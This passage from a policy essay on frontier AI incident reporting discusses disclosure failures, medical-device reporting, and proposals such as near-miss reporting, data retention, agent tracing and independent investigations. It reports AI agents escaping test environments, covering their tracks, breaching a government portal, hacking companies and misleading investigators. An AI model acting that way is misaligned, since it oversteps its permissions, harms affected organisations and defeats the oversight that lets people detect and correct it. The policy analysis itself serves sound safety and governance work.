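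Smaller incidents are plentiful. In May 2026 METR published 44 cases from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. Some escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. The four companies had given METR extensive non-public information, so they were willing to reveal such cases to an outsider they trusted.

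Companies have been less open with the organisations their agents affected. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

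OpenAI also seems to have read the EU's rule narrowly. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it did not file a report about agents that targeted RubyGems, a software library, or about others that turned a German-language website into a message board. Hennis, writing ten days earlier, says OpenAI did report the website incident. Both cite the Commission, so it is unclear which account is right. Independent security researchers revealed the RubyGems case. OpenAI said its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim of an attempted attack. OpenAI may be sincere, but this again leaves the developer to decide whether its own evidence is serious.

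Documents that companies file for other reasons are a poor substitute for incident reports, because a regulator could not rely on them to find out what had gone wrong. Researchers checked 307 AI incidents against company filings and found that the filings specifically identified only four, or about 1%. This is weak evidence of concealment, because companies write such filings for investors and can leave out an incident that is unlikely to affect their finances.

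Medicine has a system for reporting safety problems, but it does not suit AI well either. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) studied the reports in the FDA's database on about 950 devices with AI functions and concluded that the system was insufficient for assessing whether these devices were safe and effective. A report usually describes one event, such as a pump that stopped or a patient who was burned. If an AI tool begins to miss slightly more tumours after a hospital replaces its scanner, any one missed tumour may not look like a fault in the device. Someone has to compare the tool's results across many patients to detect the change, and a duty to report individual injuries does not ensure that this happens.

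### GovAI's proposals

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting start earlier and cover near misses as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of the most serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Governments would try out safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences if it reports early and candidly. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, and someone would check that they had fixed it and share the lessons with other companies.

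Extending reporting duties to near misses and internal use would close the biggest gap, since OpenAI's message board and Anthropic's first visa application both caused little or no harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should already consider near misses when they assess risks, but they do not have to report them.

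Reporting duties could bring in warnings faster than a regulator can read them, as the FDA's backlog of malfunction reports shows. The danger is smaller if the duty applies only to the few companies that develop the largest models. Even if each of the four companies in METR's study had ten times as many incidents as METR published, the total would be 440, which a small expert team could probably read in a year. The load would be much heavier if a rule counted every misbehaving agent separately, since one episode at OpenAI involved about 700 attackers, or if it required every business using AI to report every odd answer. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists how to sort incident reports among the choices that California needs to make early.

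But restricting the duty to large developers could miss dangerous systems, because size is an imperfect guide to danger. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would rather base the rules on how independently an agent can act, where people use it and what tools it has. Such rules would cover far more companies, which makes overload a more serious objection.

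Preserving data is harder to reconcile with privacy. Thirty days is too short for cases like Anthropic's visa applications, but keeping every customer's prompts for a year would create a large store of medical and legal secrets. Developers could sensibly compromise by keeping records of their own tests for much longer, since these contain less customer data. When customers use a model, the developer could record the model version, the tools involved and the type of error, and ask the customer to preserve the full conversation once someone noticed a problem.

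If the agents had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI immediately. But agents that can falsify records may also be able to remove an identifier. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that no reliable methods exist to prevent this. Records the agent cannot reach, such as logs on a separate system, are probably a safer basis for tracing than anything the agent carries.

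Companies also worry about liability, with some reason. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, information that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). SB 53 exempts reports from the state's public records law, but this does not stop officials from using them. The EU states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the facts in it could still be damaging.

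A broad safe harbour would go too far the other way, because it could protect a company that had ignored warnings for months and reported them only when exposure was near. Aviation's approach is a better model, since it waives penalties only for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A similar rule for AI could reduce regulators' penalties for companies that report early and fully, but leave victims free to sue. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggested another incentive, in which developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

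Better reporting would still leave the company writing the report, a problem that independent investigations would deal with. METR's investigators agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or how well it had responded. METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search training data. It accepts that such an investigation could take months and suggests publishing a narrower one first. Protecting commercial secrets is a fair reason to restrict what investigators publish, but a weak one for keeping the material from them.

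Publishing a weakness can also help attackers. OpenAI privately told JFrog about the flaw in its server software, which gave JFrog a chance to fix it before others could exploit it. Governments could similarly send technical details first to whoever can make the repair, and give other developers a short description of the behaviour. To search its own tests, Anthropic needed to know that agents in a test had reached the internet and attacked another company, not how OpenAI's agents had broken into a server.
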